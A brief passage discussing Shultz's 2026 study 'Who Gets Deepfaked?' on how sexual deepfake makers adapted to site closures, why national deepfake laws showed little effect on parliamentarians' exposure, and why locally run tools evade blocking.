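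Closures can also change how people make the fakes. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) describes how the makers of sexual deepfakes moved out of sight after several large public collections closed, including MrDeepFakes and CFAKE. He searched for 5,872 members of national parliaments and found that they were no less exposed in countries with specific deepfake laws, which he attributes to weak enforcement. That is plausible, but the pictures also cross borders easily, and countries with a serious problem may be more likely to pass such a law.

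Shultz also points out that many people now make the fakes with tools they have downloaded. A country block or an order to an internet provider can't stop a program that already runs on someone's own computer.
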